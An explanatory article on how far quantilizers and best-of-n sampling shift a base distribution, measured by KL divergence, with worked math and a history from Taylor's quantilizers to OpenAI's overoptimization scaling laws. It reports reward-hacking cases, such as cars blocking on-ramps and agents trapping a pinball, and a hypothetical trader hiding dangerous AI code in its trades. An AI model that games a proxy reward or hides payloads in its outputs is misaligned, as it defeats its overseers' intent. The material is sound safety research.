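# KL divergence of quantilizers and best-of-n sampling as functions of q and n

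## Two ways to select from a trusted distribution, and how to measure the shift

Quantilization and best-of-n sampling are rules for choosing a high-scoring outcome, such as a robot's action or a language model's reply, without straying far from a trusted probability distribution. Each rule turns the trusted distribution into a new one that gives high-scoring outcomes more probability. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far the new distribution is from the trusted one.

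The trusted distribution is also called the base distribution. When it is a language model, researchers call it the reference policy, where a policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to actions or replies. The reward is the score that ranks the outcomes.

Staying close to the base distribution, rather than simply taking the highest-scoring outcome, is useful because the reward is nearly always a proxy reward, which only approximates the true reward, or what people actually want. A proxy can be accurate on everything the base distribution commonly produces and badly wrong elsewhere. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward was short commutes for everyone, and the proxy was average speed. The two go together under ordinary human driving. But self-driving cars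 trained on speed alone blocked the highway on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps never moved. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under human-like driving to about −57,380. Ordinary driving gave no sign of the flaw because human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on an on-ramp. The same breakdown occurred in all five environments they tested, one of which was a language model with a learned reward.

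Learned rewards are prone to this because of their training data. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that developers train a reward model on typical outputs, so there is reason to trust it on draws from the base and much less reason to trust it on anything unusual. *when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point using a teacher, who may forget to penalize some failures but should not leave out the mistakes that the teacher makes all the time. The argument assumes that the base is decent, because staying near a base that often does harm preserves the harm.

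The common remedy is to fix a KL budget in advance and keep the trained policy within that budget of a reference policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes this as a consensus recipe. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to want a small KL: a model close to its reference policy largely keeps the abilities it had.

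### The two rules

A q-quantilizer samples from the base distribution restricted to its top fraction q by reward. For example, suppose a language model writes 1,000 drafts of a letter, and we pick one uniformly at random from the 100 with the highest reward. This is approximately a 0.1-quantilizer. The reward only determines which drafts are in the top tenth, so the best draft is as likely to be picked as the hundredth best.

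The idea comes from Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety. MIRI's *New paper*, the 2015 announcement of Taylor's work, suggests using the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them, as the base distribution. A quantilizer with that base is a compromise between a human and a pure maximizer.

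The best 100 of 1,000 drafts only approximate the top tenth of the base distribution, because the drafts are a sample. On average, about 96 of them belong to the true top tenth, and the other four or so fall just short. Sriraman and Block analyze this sort-and-pick procedure under a different name, as a regularized form of best-of-n. Anyone who knows the cut-off score can sample from the top tenth exactly by drawing from the base until a draft clears it, which takes ten draws on average. Beirami and colleagues call this method rewind-and-repeat.

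Best-of-n is even simpler. It draws n independent samples from the base distribution and returns the one with the highest reward. In a 2022 post on the mathematics of the method, OpenAI called it perhaps the simplest of the many ways to optimize a proxy.

Selection gets stronger as n increases or q decreases. At n = 1 or q = 1, the output is an ordinary draw from the base. As n goes to infinity or q goes to zero, both rules approach pure maximization over whatever the base can produce.

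### Rank, and the shape of each rule

Both rules use the reward only to rank outcomes, so doubling every score would change neither rule's behavior. We can therefore replace the raw reward with an outcome's rank u, the fraction of the base distribution that scores no higher than it does. Rank lies between 0 and 1, and an outcome at u = 0.9 scores at least as well as 90% of the base distribution.

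An atom is a single outcome, or a group of outcomes with tied rewards, that has positive probability under the base. If there are no atoms, the rank of a base draw is uniform on [0,1]. For example, the probability that the rank is at or below 0.3 is exactly 0.3, because the outcomes with those ranks are the bottom 30% of the base. Every atom-free base therefore has the same distribution on the rank scale, whether its outcomes are letters, robot actions or chess moves.

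Real language models have atoms, since they can write only finitely many replies of a given length. Beirami and colleagues handle this by assigning each outcome an interval of [0,1] whose length equals the outcome's probability. To draw from the base distribution, one picks a uniformly random point in [0,1] and takes the outcome whose interval contains it. When every interval is tiny, treating the distribution as atom-free is a good approximation and is much easier to work with.

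The probability ratio of an outcome is its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the base distribution. Plotting this ratio against rank shows the whole effect of a selection rule. For a q-quantilizer, the plot is a step function, equal to 1/q on the top fraction q of the base distribution and zero below it. The ratio on the top fraction must be 1/q for the total probability to be 1.

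Best-of-n gives a probability ratio that is a smooth curve. The highest of n ranks is at most u exactly when all n are, which has probability uⁿ for independent draws. The probability ratio at u is the derivative of uⁿ, which is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove the same formula for any base and reward without atoms in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*.

Setting q to 0.1 and n to 10 puts the two shapes side by side:

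| Rank u | Ratio, 0.1-quantilizer | Ratio, best of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 1.34 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 6.30 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 9.14 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 |

The two curves reach the same maximum height but have different shapes. Best of 10 favors better drafts across the whole range, including within the top tenth, where the quantilizer keeps the base's relative probabilities. But best of 10 also returns a draft from outside the top tenth about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), which the quantilizer never does. Very poor drafts are still rare with best of 10, which returns one from the bottom half of the base once in 1,024 tries on average.

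### KL divergence

KL divergence boils such a curve down to a single number. Write B for the base distribution and P for the new one. Then

D(P‖B) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / B(x) ),

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. In words, it is the average, under the new distribution, of the log of the probability ratio. Where there are no atoms an integral replaces the sum, and since the ratio under either rule depends only on rank, the integral can run over u: with r(u) for the ratio at rank u, the KL is the integral of r(u) · log r(u) from 0 to 1. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. One way to read it is as evidence. If someone receives drafts without knowing whether selection took place, the KL is the average weight of evidence per draft that it did, when in fact it did.

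The logarithms here are natural, so KL divergence is in nats. Base-2 logarithms would give it in bits, and one bit equals ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

Beirami and colleagues use a case small enough to do by hand. A model has two possible outputs, one good and one bad, each with probability 1/2. Best of 2 returns the bad one only if both draws are bad, so the new probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4. The probability ratios are 1.5 for the good output and 0.5 for the bad, and the KL is

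¾ · ln 1.5 + ¼ · ln 0.5 ≈ 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131 nats,

or about 0.19 bits. A rule that always returned the good output would have a ratio of 2 and a KL of ln 2, exactly one bit.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Inverting the ratio and averaging under the base gives 0.144 nats for the same pair, which is only slightly different. But for a quantilizer with q below 1, the reversed divergence is infinite, because the base gives positive probability to outcomes that the quantilizer never returns. Throughout the literature on these rules, KL means the divergence of the new distribution relative to the base.

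### What an average can hide

Because KL is an average of logarithms, a large change in the probability of a rare outcome adds little to it. For example, if a new distribution raises an outcome's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand and scales everything else down evenly, the outcome becomes a thousand times more likely, but the KL is only about 0.006 nats. That is less than a twentieth of the figure for best of 2 in the two-output case. KL is therefore a poor measure of the change if the outcome is a catastrophe.

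The maximum ratio, which is the largest probability ratio over all outcomes, catches this. It caps how much likelier any event can become, and it equals 1/q for a quantilizer and n for best-of-n when there are no atoms. Its logarithm and the KL belong to one family, the Rényi divergences, which van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, survey in detail. Each member has an order α, and for α other than 1 and infinity the formula is

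D_α(P‖B) = 1/(α−1) · log Σ P(x)^α · B(x)^(1−α).

As α approaches 1 this becomes the KL, and as α goes to infinity it becomes the log of the maximum ratio. The value never falls as α rises, so the KL never exceeds the log of the maximum ratio. For best of 2 on the two-output model, the KL is 0.131 and the log of the maximum ratio is ln 1.5, about 0.405. Van Erven and Harremoës also point out that α makes no difference when one distribution is the other restricted to a set of outcomes, with relative probabilities unchanged. A quantilizer is such a restriction, so its KL and the log of its maximum ratio both equal log(1/q).

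Unlike these quantities, win rate measures whether the selected outcomes are better, at least according to the reward. It is the probability that a draw from the new distribution outscores a draw from the base, with ties counting one half. Win rate is 50% with no selection and 62.5% for best of 2 on the two-output model.

Exponential tilting produces the distribution with the highest mean reward for a given KL divergence from the base distribution, so it is a benchmark for other selection rules. It multiplies each base probability by the exponential of a constant times the reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

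### One number for two rules

A KL budget makes no distinction between distributions with the same KL, which may be a mistake. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself through trial and error. They concluded that KL is the wrong measure for comparing how hard two different methods optimize. As OpenAI's post puts it, "not all nats are equal." A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL without changing the score. It can also change its behavior substantially through a small, well-aimed shift that adds little KL.

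It is less clear how far that warning applies to quantilizers and best-of-n. Both select outcomes only by their reward rank, so none of their KL comes from changes that don't affect the reward, and the drift that Gao and colleagues describe cannot arise. But they reweight the trusted distribution differently. A 0.1-quantilizer and best-of-10 both have a maximum ratio of 10, yet without atoms their KLs are 2.30 and 1.40 nats. Raising n until the KLs match would push the maximum ratio for best-of-n above 10. It is therefore still unclear whether KL alone is enough to judge, for a given q or n, how well the chosen outcomes score and how much can go wrong when the reward is mistaken.

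## 2015 to 2018: quantilizers, the value log(1/q) and the cost guarantee

The KL of a quantilizer is easy to compute, because every outcome that it can return has the same probability ratio. When the base has no atoms, that ratio is 1/q, so its average log is simply log(1/q). On the rank scale, the top fraction has width q, so the integral is

D(P‖B) = q · (1/q) · log(1/q) = log(1/q).

This gives 2.30 nats for q = 0.1 and 4.61 for q = 0.01.

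The constant ratio is also why every other Rényi divergence has this value. For order α, the sum in the formula is the average under the base distribution of the ratio raised to the power α, which is q · (1/q)^α. Its log is (α − 1) · log(1/q), and dividing by α − 1 leaves log(1/q). Order zero gives the same value, since Van Erven and Harremoës define it as minus the log of the base probability of everything the new distribution can return, which here is −log q.

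This agreement is unusual, because a rule with maximum ratio M has a KL of log M only if every outcome it returns has ratio M. Such a rule samples from the base distribution restricted to a set of probability 1/M. Any set of that probability gives the same KL, so a rule that sampled from the worst tenth of the drafts would also have a KL of 2.30 nats.

### Bits of selection

The KL divergence of a quantilizer is log₂(1/q) bits, so each halving of q adds one bit. It is 3 bits for a 1/8-quantilizer and about 6.6 bits for a 0.01-quantilizer.

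This fits an older way of measuring optimization. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed counting the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved and dividing by the total number of outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of someone who achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the amount of optimization is −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits.

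We can apply this score to a quantilizer by measuring the space with the base distribution. Every outcome the quantilizer returns scores at least log₂(1/q) bits, and the average is about 1.44 bits above that minimum, since most of the outcomes are above the cutoff. But a draw from the base also averages about 1.44 bits, by chance. The quantilizer's average gain over the base is therefore exactly log₂(1/q) bits, which equals the KL divergence.

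The bits can also be counted as the length of a message. Suppose two people share a long list of random draws from the base. Each draw has probability q of being in the top fraction q, so the first one that is usually appears around position 1/q, and stating its position takes roughly log₂(1/q) bits. An optimizer that can only send messages of about that length can therefore score about as well as a q-quantilizer. It isn't necessarily as safe, because with a fixed list it picks the same output every time, and that output might have had a probability of one in a billion under the base. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would return that output with probability at most one in ten million.

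### The cost guarantee

Jessica Taylor's argument for quantilizers was about harm that the reward leaves out. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of posts on the subject, dates Taylor's first post on it to 28 September 2015. The argument represents the missing harm by a cost function c, which assigns each outcome a number that is zero or higher. Nobody needs to know what c is. The only assumption is that its average under the base is tolerable, as it might be if the base imitates people whose behavior we already accept. Taylor then required that

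E_P[c] ≤ (1/q) · E_B[c] for every cost function c ≥ 0,

where E_P and E_B are averages under the new distribution and the base.

A q-quantilizer meets this requirement because it makes no outcome more than 1/q times as likely, so each outcome's contribution to the expected cost grows by at most that factor. For example, MIRI describes an agent tasked with making money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. If human traders would cause a crash once in a million days, a 0.1-quantilizer based on their behavior would cause one at most once in 100,000 days. The same reasoning applies to the risk that an agent that seeks only good-enough results might build a maximizer to get them. A 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times as likely to do this as the people it is based on.

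The factor 1/q is the worst case and occurs when all of the cost is in the top fraction q. If cost is independent of reward, selection leaves the expected cost unchanged, and if only low-scoring outcomes are costly, it falls to zero.

Conversely, any rule that satisfies Taylor's requirement must have a maximum ratio P(x)/B(x) of at most 1/q. Suppose some outcome x has a ratio above 1/q, and let the cost be 1/B(x) at x and zero everywhere else. The expected cost is then 1 under the base and P(x)/B(x) under the new distribution, which is more than 1/q, so the rule violates the requirement. If x has zero probability under the base but not under the new distribution, the expected cost under the new distribution has no limit, because the cost at x can be arbitrarily large without changing the expected cost under the base.

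Requiring the guarantee for every cost function is therefore the same as capping the maximum ratio. A cap on KL would not be enough. In the earlier example, where an outcome's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the KL is only 0.006 nats, but if all the cost is in that outcome, the expected cost rises a thousandfold. A 0.1-quantilizer has a KL hundreds of times larger but can raise the expected cost at most tenfold.

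The allowed cost doubles with each extra bit of selection, so ten bits allow a factor of 1,024. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives this as a reason for pessimism, because quantilizing a generative model gains few bits and greatly weakens the safety guarantee. According to the post, larger models with longer training would probably be more capable. The concern about the guarantee is fair, although the actual cost may grow much less than the guarantee allows.

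### Why the best rule is a quantilizer

Among rules that satisfy Taylor's requirement, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected reward. The requirement limits each outcome to 1/q times its base probability, so the best strategy is to give the highest-scoring outcome its full allowance, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The outcomes included then have a total base probability of q, and all lower-scoring outcomes get probability zero. If the limit were on KL instead, the best rule would be exponential tilting, which gives some probability to every outcome that has nonzero base probability.

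The theorem doesn't say which q to use, but the cost bound helps with that. Suppose the reward for a letter is 100 times its rank, and the hidden cost averages 0.5 points under the base. The average reward of a q-quantilizer is 100 · (1 − q/2), and the worst possible expected cost is 0.5/q:

| q | Average reward | Worst expected cost | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
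| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |

The best choice here is q = 0.1. Lowering q to 0.01 gains 4.5 points of reward but raises the possible loss by 45 points, which makes the guarantee no better than with no selection.

All this relies on the assumption that costs are never negative, so that the reward can overlook harms but not benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what happens without it. Write k for the largest average loss that the hidden part of the reward can cause under the base, and let the hidden part add at most c̄ points to any single outcome. The true reward of a q-quantilizer then averages at least

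E_P[reward] − k/q − (1 − q) · c̄/q.

The last term can be large. If the reward for letters could miss benefits of up to 10 points, the guarantee at q = 0.1 would fall from 90 to 0. A small average loss under the base could come from heavy losses on a few letters, offset by benefits on all the others. The quantilizer could make the heavy losses ten times as common, while the benefits are already at their limit. The best q would then be about 0.46, with a guaranteed average of about 64.

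If the hidden benefits and hidden losses are both unlimited, a quantilizer with q below 1 has no guarantee, and only copying the base exactly has one. If the losses are limited, either copying the base or maximizing the reward gives the best guarantee. MIRI mentions the related weakness that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of human play as the base. In one, a car between two hills had to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewarded moving right, and an agent trained on the proxy stayed on the right-hand hill. In another, the proxy for a hopping robot was forward lean, and the trained agent leaned until it fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the trained agent trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. The quantilizers earned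 a higher true reward than these agents on every task. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer for the hopping robot also did substantially better than plain imitation of the human players, but on the car and pinball tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

The theory's guarantee applied to only one of the three tasks, Pinball, because the hidden part of its reward was never positive. So the experiments are weak evidence about the theorem, but they do show how hard it is to build a real quantilizer. Carey's were neural networks trained on a few hundred to a few thousand recordings, and they only approximated the top fraction.

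### Ties and large atoms

The KL is lower than log(1/q) when the cutoff falls inside an atom. Taylor's definition gives outcomes above the cutoff the full ratio of 1/q and gives the atom the remaining probability.

Write q_above for the base probability strictly above the atom and m for the probability of the atom itself. The quantilizer needs only a share a = (q − q_above)/m of the atom to fill its top fraction. The atom's ratio is therefore a/q instead of 1/q. Putting the two ratios into the definition of KL gives

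D(P‖B) = log(1/q) − ((q − q_above)/q) · log(1/a).

The correction is zero if the cutoff falls at the bottom edge of the atom, where a = 1. Otherwise the KL is below log(1/q).

The correction can be large, as with a fair coin where heads has the higher reward. With q = 1/4, the top quarter lies entirely within heads, so the quantilizer always returns heads. The KL is log 2 (0.693 nats), half the log 4 given by the simple formula log(1/q), and it stays at log 2 for any smaller q. With q = 3/4, the quantilizer returns heads with probability 2/3 and tails with probability 1/3. The KL is about 0.057 nats, compared with 0.288 from the simple formula. The usual formula for best-of-n also overstates the KL on this coin.

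Taylor's guarantee still holds, because the ratio never exceeds 1/q. But the KL may no longer equal the log of the maximum ratio. At q = 3/4, the maximum ratio for the coin is 4/3 and its log is 0.288, about five times the KL.

The correction is negligible for small atoms. It equals (m/q) · a · log(1/a), and a · log(1/a) is at most 1/e (about 0.37), so the correction never exceeds 0.37 · m/q. If no reply has a probability above one in a million and no two replies have the same reward, a 0.01-quantilizer is within 0.00004 nats of log(1/q).

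Tied rewards are a more practical concern. Suppose a language model answers a math question correctly 30% of the time, in many different wordings, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The effect of setting q = 0.1 depends on how the quantilizer treats ties. Taylor's 2015 definition and the one in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) both scale the whole tied group evenly, so the quantilizer samples from all the correct answers, with a KL of log(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats, and a maximum ratio of 3.3.

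Carey instead puts tied outcomes in an arbitrary order, following a later paper by Taylor, and splits only the outcome at the cutoff. Under that definition, the quantilizer samples from an arbitrary third of the correct answers, its KL is about 2.30 nats and its maximum ratio is 10. Both versions always give a correct answer, so Carey's moves further from the base without being more accurate. Even scaling is therefore the better convention when many outcomes are tied.

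### More than one decision

The guarantee weakens quickly when an agent makes many decisions. Taylor illustrated this with two identical games. In each, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as a reward, and the base distribution is uniform over these numbers.

Suppose first that we quantilize each game separately with q = 1/8, so that both numbers are between 0.875 and 1. Those pairs fill a square with 1/64 of the area of all possible pairs, so the maximum ratio is 64. If all the cost is in that square, the expected cost is 64 times that of the base. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that Rényi divergences add over independent choices, so the KL is 2 log 8, or 4.16 nats.

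We can also quantilize the pair of numbers as a single decision, again with q = 1/8. The top eighth of all pairs by total reward is the triangle where the two numbers add up to at least 1.5. The maximum ratio is now 8 and the KL is log 8, or 2.08 nats. The average total reward is 1.67, compared with 1.875 for separate quantilizers and 1 for the base.

Some of that difference in reward is due to weaker selection. Choosing separately while keeping the joint ratio at 8 would require q = 1/√8, or about 0.35, in each game, and the average total would then be 1.65. Choosing jointly gives a slightly higher average total for the same maximum ratio and KL, as the optimality theorem implies.

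With T separate decisions, the KL is T · log(1/q) and the worst-case cost factor is (1/q)^T. For twenty decisions at q = 1/2, this factor is more than a million. MIRI's announcement lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

The guarantee is much stronger if the total cost is a sum of separate costs, one for each decision, because each cost then grows by a factor of at most 1/q, and so does the sum. In the two games, the bound would be a factor of 8 even with separate quantilizers.

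Taylor warned against relying on this additive assumption, however, with the example of a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute. The base chooses between them by flipping a fair coin. Unknown to the designers, another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. A trader could choose its trades to spell out the code of a dangerous AI. No single trade would be more than twice as likely as under the base, so adding up the costs of separate trades would give a total of at most twice the base's. But the complete sequence would be 2^1,000,000 times as likely, and the trader's KL divergence from the base would be a million bits. Quantilizing each minute independently would not produce such a sequence, but the additive assumption does not rule it out.

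In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, extended the additive case to finite Markov decision processes (MDPs), which model an agent moving between a finite number of states. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each state has a known reward and an unknown penalty of zero or more. The agent's policy determines how often it visits each state, with earlier visits usually given more weight. V denotes the agent's visit frequencies, and V_B denotes those of the reference policy.

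Kosoy allowed any penalty that averages at most 1 under the reference policy and asked which policy does best if the penalty is as bad as possible. With η for the weight on the penalty, the guaranteed value of a policy is

E_V[reward] − η · exp( D_∞(V‖V_B) ).

The exponential of the order-infinity divergence is the maximum ratio, here between visit frequencies. The proof uses the same idea as Taylor's. The worst penalty falls entirely on the state with the highest ratio, where it can be as large as 1/V_B without its average exceeding the limit.

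If the agent could choose any visit frequencies, the solution would be an ordinary quantilizer over states. But the agent may have to pass through some states to reach others, so the best policy no longer has a simple description as sampling from a top fraction. The best policy may also need to be random, unlike an ordinary optimal policy. Linear programming can still find it in polynomial time, so the problem isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

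In this setting, KL can be less than the log of the maximum ratio even without a tie. Suppose a robot starts in a hall and then enters one of ten rooms, and the hall and the room each count for half of its visits. The reference policy picks a room at random, so each room has a frequency of 5%. A policy that always enters the same room raises that room's frequency to 50%, a ratio of 10, while the hall's ratio stays at 1. The KL between the visit frequencies is half of log 10, or 1.15 nats, but the penalty in Kosoy's formula depends on the maximum ratio, which is 10.

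## 2020 to 2022: the best-of-n formula and its use to measure optimization

The KL of best-of-n takes slightly more work to find than the KL of a quantilizer, because the probability ratio changes with rank. When the base has no atoms, the ratio at rank u is n·uⁿ⁻¹, and its log splits into two parts:

log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) = log n + (n − 1) · log u.

The KL is the average of this log over the outcomes that best-of-n returns. Since log n is constant, we only need the average of log u. The ranks of the returned outcomes have density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so integrating by parts from 0 to 1 gives

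∫ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log u du = [uⁿ · log u] − ∫ uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0 − 1/n.

The bracket is zero at both ends, because log 1 = 0 and uⁿ · log u goes to zero as u does. With −1/n as the average of log u, the KL is

D(P‖B) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The 1/n also follows without calculus. For a single draw from the base, −log u has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The best of n draws has the smallest of n such values, and the minimum of n independent exponential values with mean 1 has mean 1/n.

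The formula depends only on n, so when there are no atoms, the KL is the same for every prompt, model and reward. The two-output model in the earlier example has atoms, so its best-of-2 KL was 0.131 nats rather than the formula's 0.193. Beirami and colleagues later showed that the formula is only an upper bound when there are atoms.

### Why the value is almost one nat below log n

A natural first guess for the KL divergence of best-of-n is log n. On average, one of n draws is in the top 1/n of the base distribution, so best-of-n resembles a quantilizer with q = 1/n, whose KL is exactly log n. OpenAI's 2022 post calls this guess roughly correct.

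Log n overestimates the KL divergence of best-of-n because the probability ratio equals n only at the very top of the ranking. If an outcome's quantile is u = 1 − s/n, then s measures its distance from the top in units of 1/n. For large n, the ratio is about n·e⁻ˢ, so its log is about log n − s. The winning draw has an average s of n/(n + 1), just under 1, so the average log ratio, which is the KL, is about log n − 1. A quantilizer with q = 1/n keeps a ratio of n from s = 0 to s = 1, so its KL is log n. When n is large, best-of-n also returns an outcome from outside the top 1/n about 37% of the time.

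| n | Naive guess, log n | KL of best-of-n (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.00 |

The naive guess of log n is more than three times the true KL divergence at n = 2 but only 10% above it at n = 60,000. Doubling the number of draws from n to 2n adds log 2 − 1/(2n) nats. The first doubling adds only 0.19 nats, and the increase approaches 0.69 nats (one bit) as n grows.

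For large n, the formula implies that reaching a KL of K nats takes about e^(K+1) draws, so each further nat multiplies the number of draws by e, or about 2.7. Ten nats take about 60,000 draws, and twenty take about 1.3 billion.

### Early uses, in summarization and web browsing

The formula is convenient because researchers only need to know n to use it. To measure the KL divergence of a fine-tuned language model from the original, they have to sample replies from the fine-tuned model, compute the probability of each under both models, and average the log of the ratio.

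Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) stated the formula without proof in an appendix footnote to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They collected human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained reward models on those comparisons. They then used the reward models to train a summarizer, mostly with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the model changes at each update. They used best-of-n to test the reward models' scores.

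One of these scores was ROUGE, an older automatic metric that measures the overlap between a summary and a human-written one. Stiennon and colleagues drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from a 1.3-billion-parameter model, kept the one with the highest score, and asked people how good it was. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the summaries, so they could compare ROUGE with the reward models despite their different scales. Summaries chosen by ROUGE peaked in quality at a smaller n than those chosen by the reward models, and at a substantially lower level. By the formula, the largest n corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.63 nats.

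The footnote supports a comparison of best-of-n with PPO. Stiennon and colleagues found that, at the same average reward, people judged summaries from the two methods to be about equally good, but the PPO model had a larger KL divergence from the starting model. They did not publish the numbers for this comparison.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" tested what happens when PPO optimizes against a reward model too heavily. Summaries improved under light optimization and then got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. One of the policies sampled had a KL of 250. If that is in nats, best-of-n would need about 10¹⁰⁹ samples per post to reach the same KL.

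A year later, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used best-of-n as a main method in *WebGPT*. They first trained versions of GPT-3 on human demonstrations to answer questions by searching the web through a text browser. They then improved the answers with a reward model, using either best-of-n or PPO. Their three main models were a 760-million-parameter model with best of 4, a 13-billion-parameter model with best of 16, and a 175-billion-parameter model with best of 64. The formula gives KL divergences of 0.64, 1.84 and 3.17 nats for these values of n.

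People preferred the largest model's answers with best of 64 to its answers without selection 68% of the time. With reinforcement learning instead of best-of-n, they preferred the trained model's answers 58% of the time. Yet the reinforcement-learned model's KL divergence from its starting point was about 12 nats, nearly four times that of best of 64. For the smaller models trained with reinforcement learning, the divergence was 10.5 and 6.8 nats.

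KL may not be the main reason for this large difference in gain per nat. Nakano and colleagues point out that a model with 64 attempts can visit many more websites and choose among the answers with hindsight. They had also trained the reward model mostly on answers from the imitation model and from best-of-n, so it may have been more reliable for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also requires hyperparameter tuning, unlike best-of-n.

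### Measuring the reward for every n at once

In a plot of reward against KL, the formula gives the values on the horizontal axis. The vertical axis shows the true reward of the selected answers, which can require many samples to estimate. For example, running best-of-1,000 a hundred times would take 100,000 answers and give only 100 data points.

Nakano and colleagues found a cheaper method. Draw N answers, where N is at least n, and sort them by proxy reward from worst to best. Then consider every possible group of n answers. The answer in position i wins its group only if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. The share of groups that it wins is therefore

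C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Averaging the true rewards with these shares as weights gives an unbiased estimate for best-of-n. With four answers and n = 2, for example, the weights from worst to best are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The same four answers also serve for n = 3, with weights 0, 0, 1/4 and 3/4.

WebGPT used a second reward model, trained on separate data, in place of the true reward. Its estimates matched human preferences well up to n = 64. Nakano and colleagues expected the estimates to become too optimistic at larger n, because strong enough selection would also exploit the second model's errors.

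### KL as the amount of optimization

Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao used the formula and the estimator together in an April 2022 OpenAI post. They measured success by the average true reward and the amount of optimization by the KL divergence from the base distribution.

The post's motivating example is a rule that samples from the base distribution until a draw lands in a chosen set. The KL divergence is then minus the log of the set's probability under the base distribution. If the set is the top fraction q, this equals log(1/q), the KL divergence of a quantilizer, although the post does not mention quantilizers.

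Hilton and Gao also stated the condition on the best-of-n formula, which the 2020 footnote had left out: the distribution must have no atoms.

The main drawback of best-of-n, according to the post, is that its KL grows only as the log of n. In OpenAI's work on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true reward started to fall. Matching that with best-of-n would take the 60,000 draws in the table for every reply. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, but it only has to be run once, and afterwards each reply takes a single draw.

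Hilton and Gao wrote that "not all nats are equal." They observed that for small KL budgets, best-of-n achieves more optimization per nat than reinforcement learning. At large KLs, reinforcement learning needs less computation than best-of-n.

### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

In October 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward rises and then falls as optimization against a proxy increases. Doing this with human judges would have required far too many judgments, so they replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model.

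They used a language model to generate pairs of replies to the same prompt and labeled the reply with the higher gold score as better. They held back a tenth of the 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and recorded the gold score during optimization. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1.

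The results fit two simple curves when plotted against d, the square root of the KL:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·log d)

R is the gold score, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. The square root of the KL is a natural scale because KL behaves like a squared distance. For example, moving the mean of a normal distribution by δ standard deviations without changing its width gives a KL of δ²/2.

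For best-of-n, the curve is α·√KL − β·KL. The first term dominates at small KL and the second at large KL, so the gold score rises to a peak at d = √KL = α/(2β) and then falls. For illustration, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL of 6.25 nats and an n of about 1,400. At n = 60,000 the gold score would be 1.16. If the curve still held at 25 nats, selection would be no better than the unmodified policy there, and worse beyond that.

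The curve for reinforcement learning falls more slowly after its peak than the best-of-n curve, because log d grows more slowly than d. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They tried forms with a finite slope there, but one extrapolated substantially worse and another needed an extra constant.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its best-of-n curve using data only up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats. The curve then predicted new results up to n = 60,000 well. This is better evidence than a close fit to the original data, although it covers only one family of models and one kind of task.

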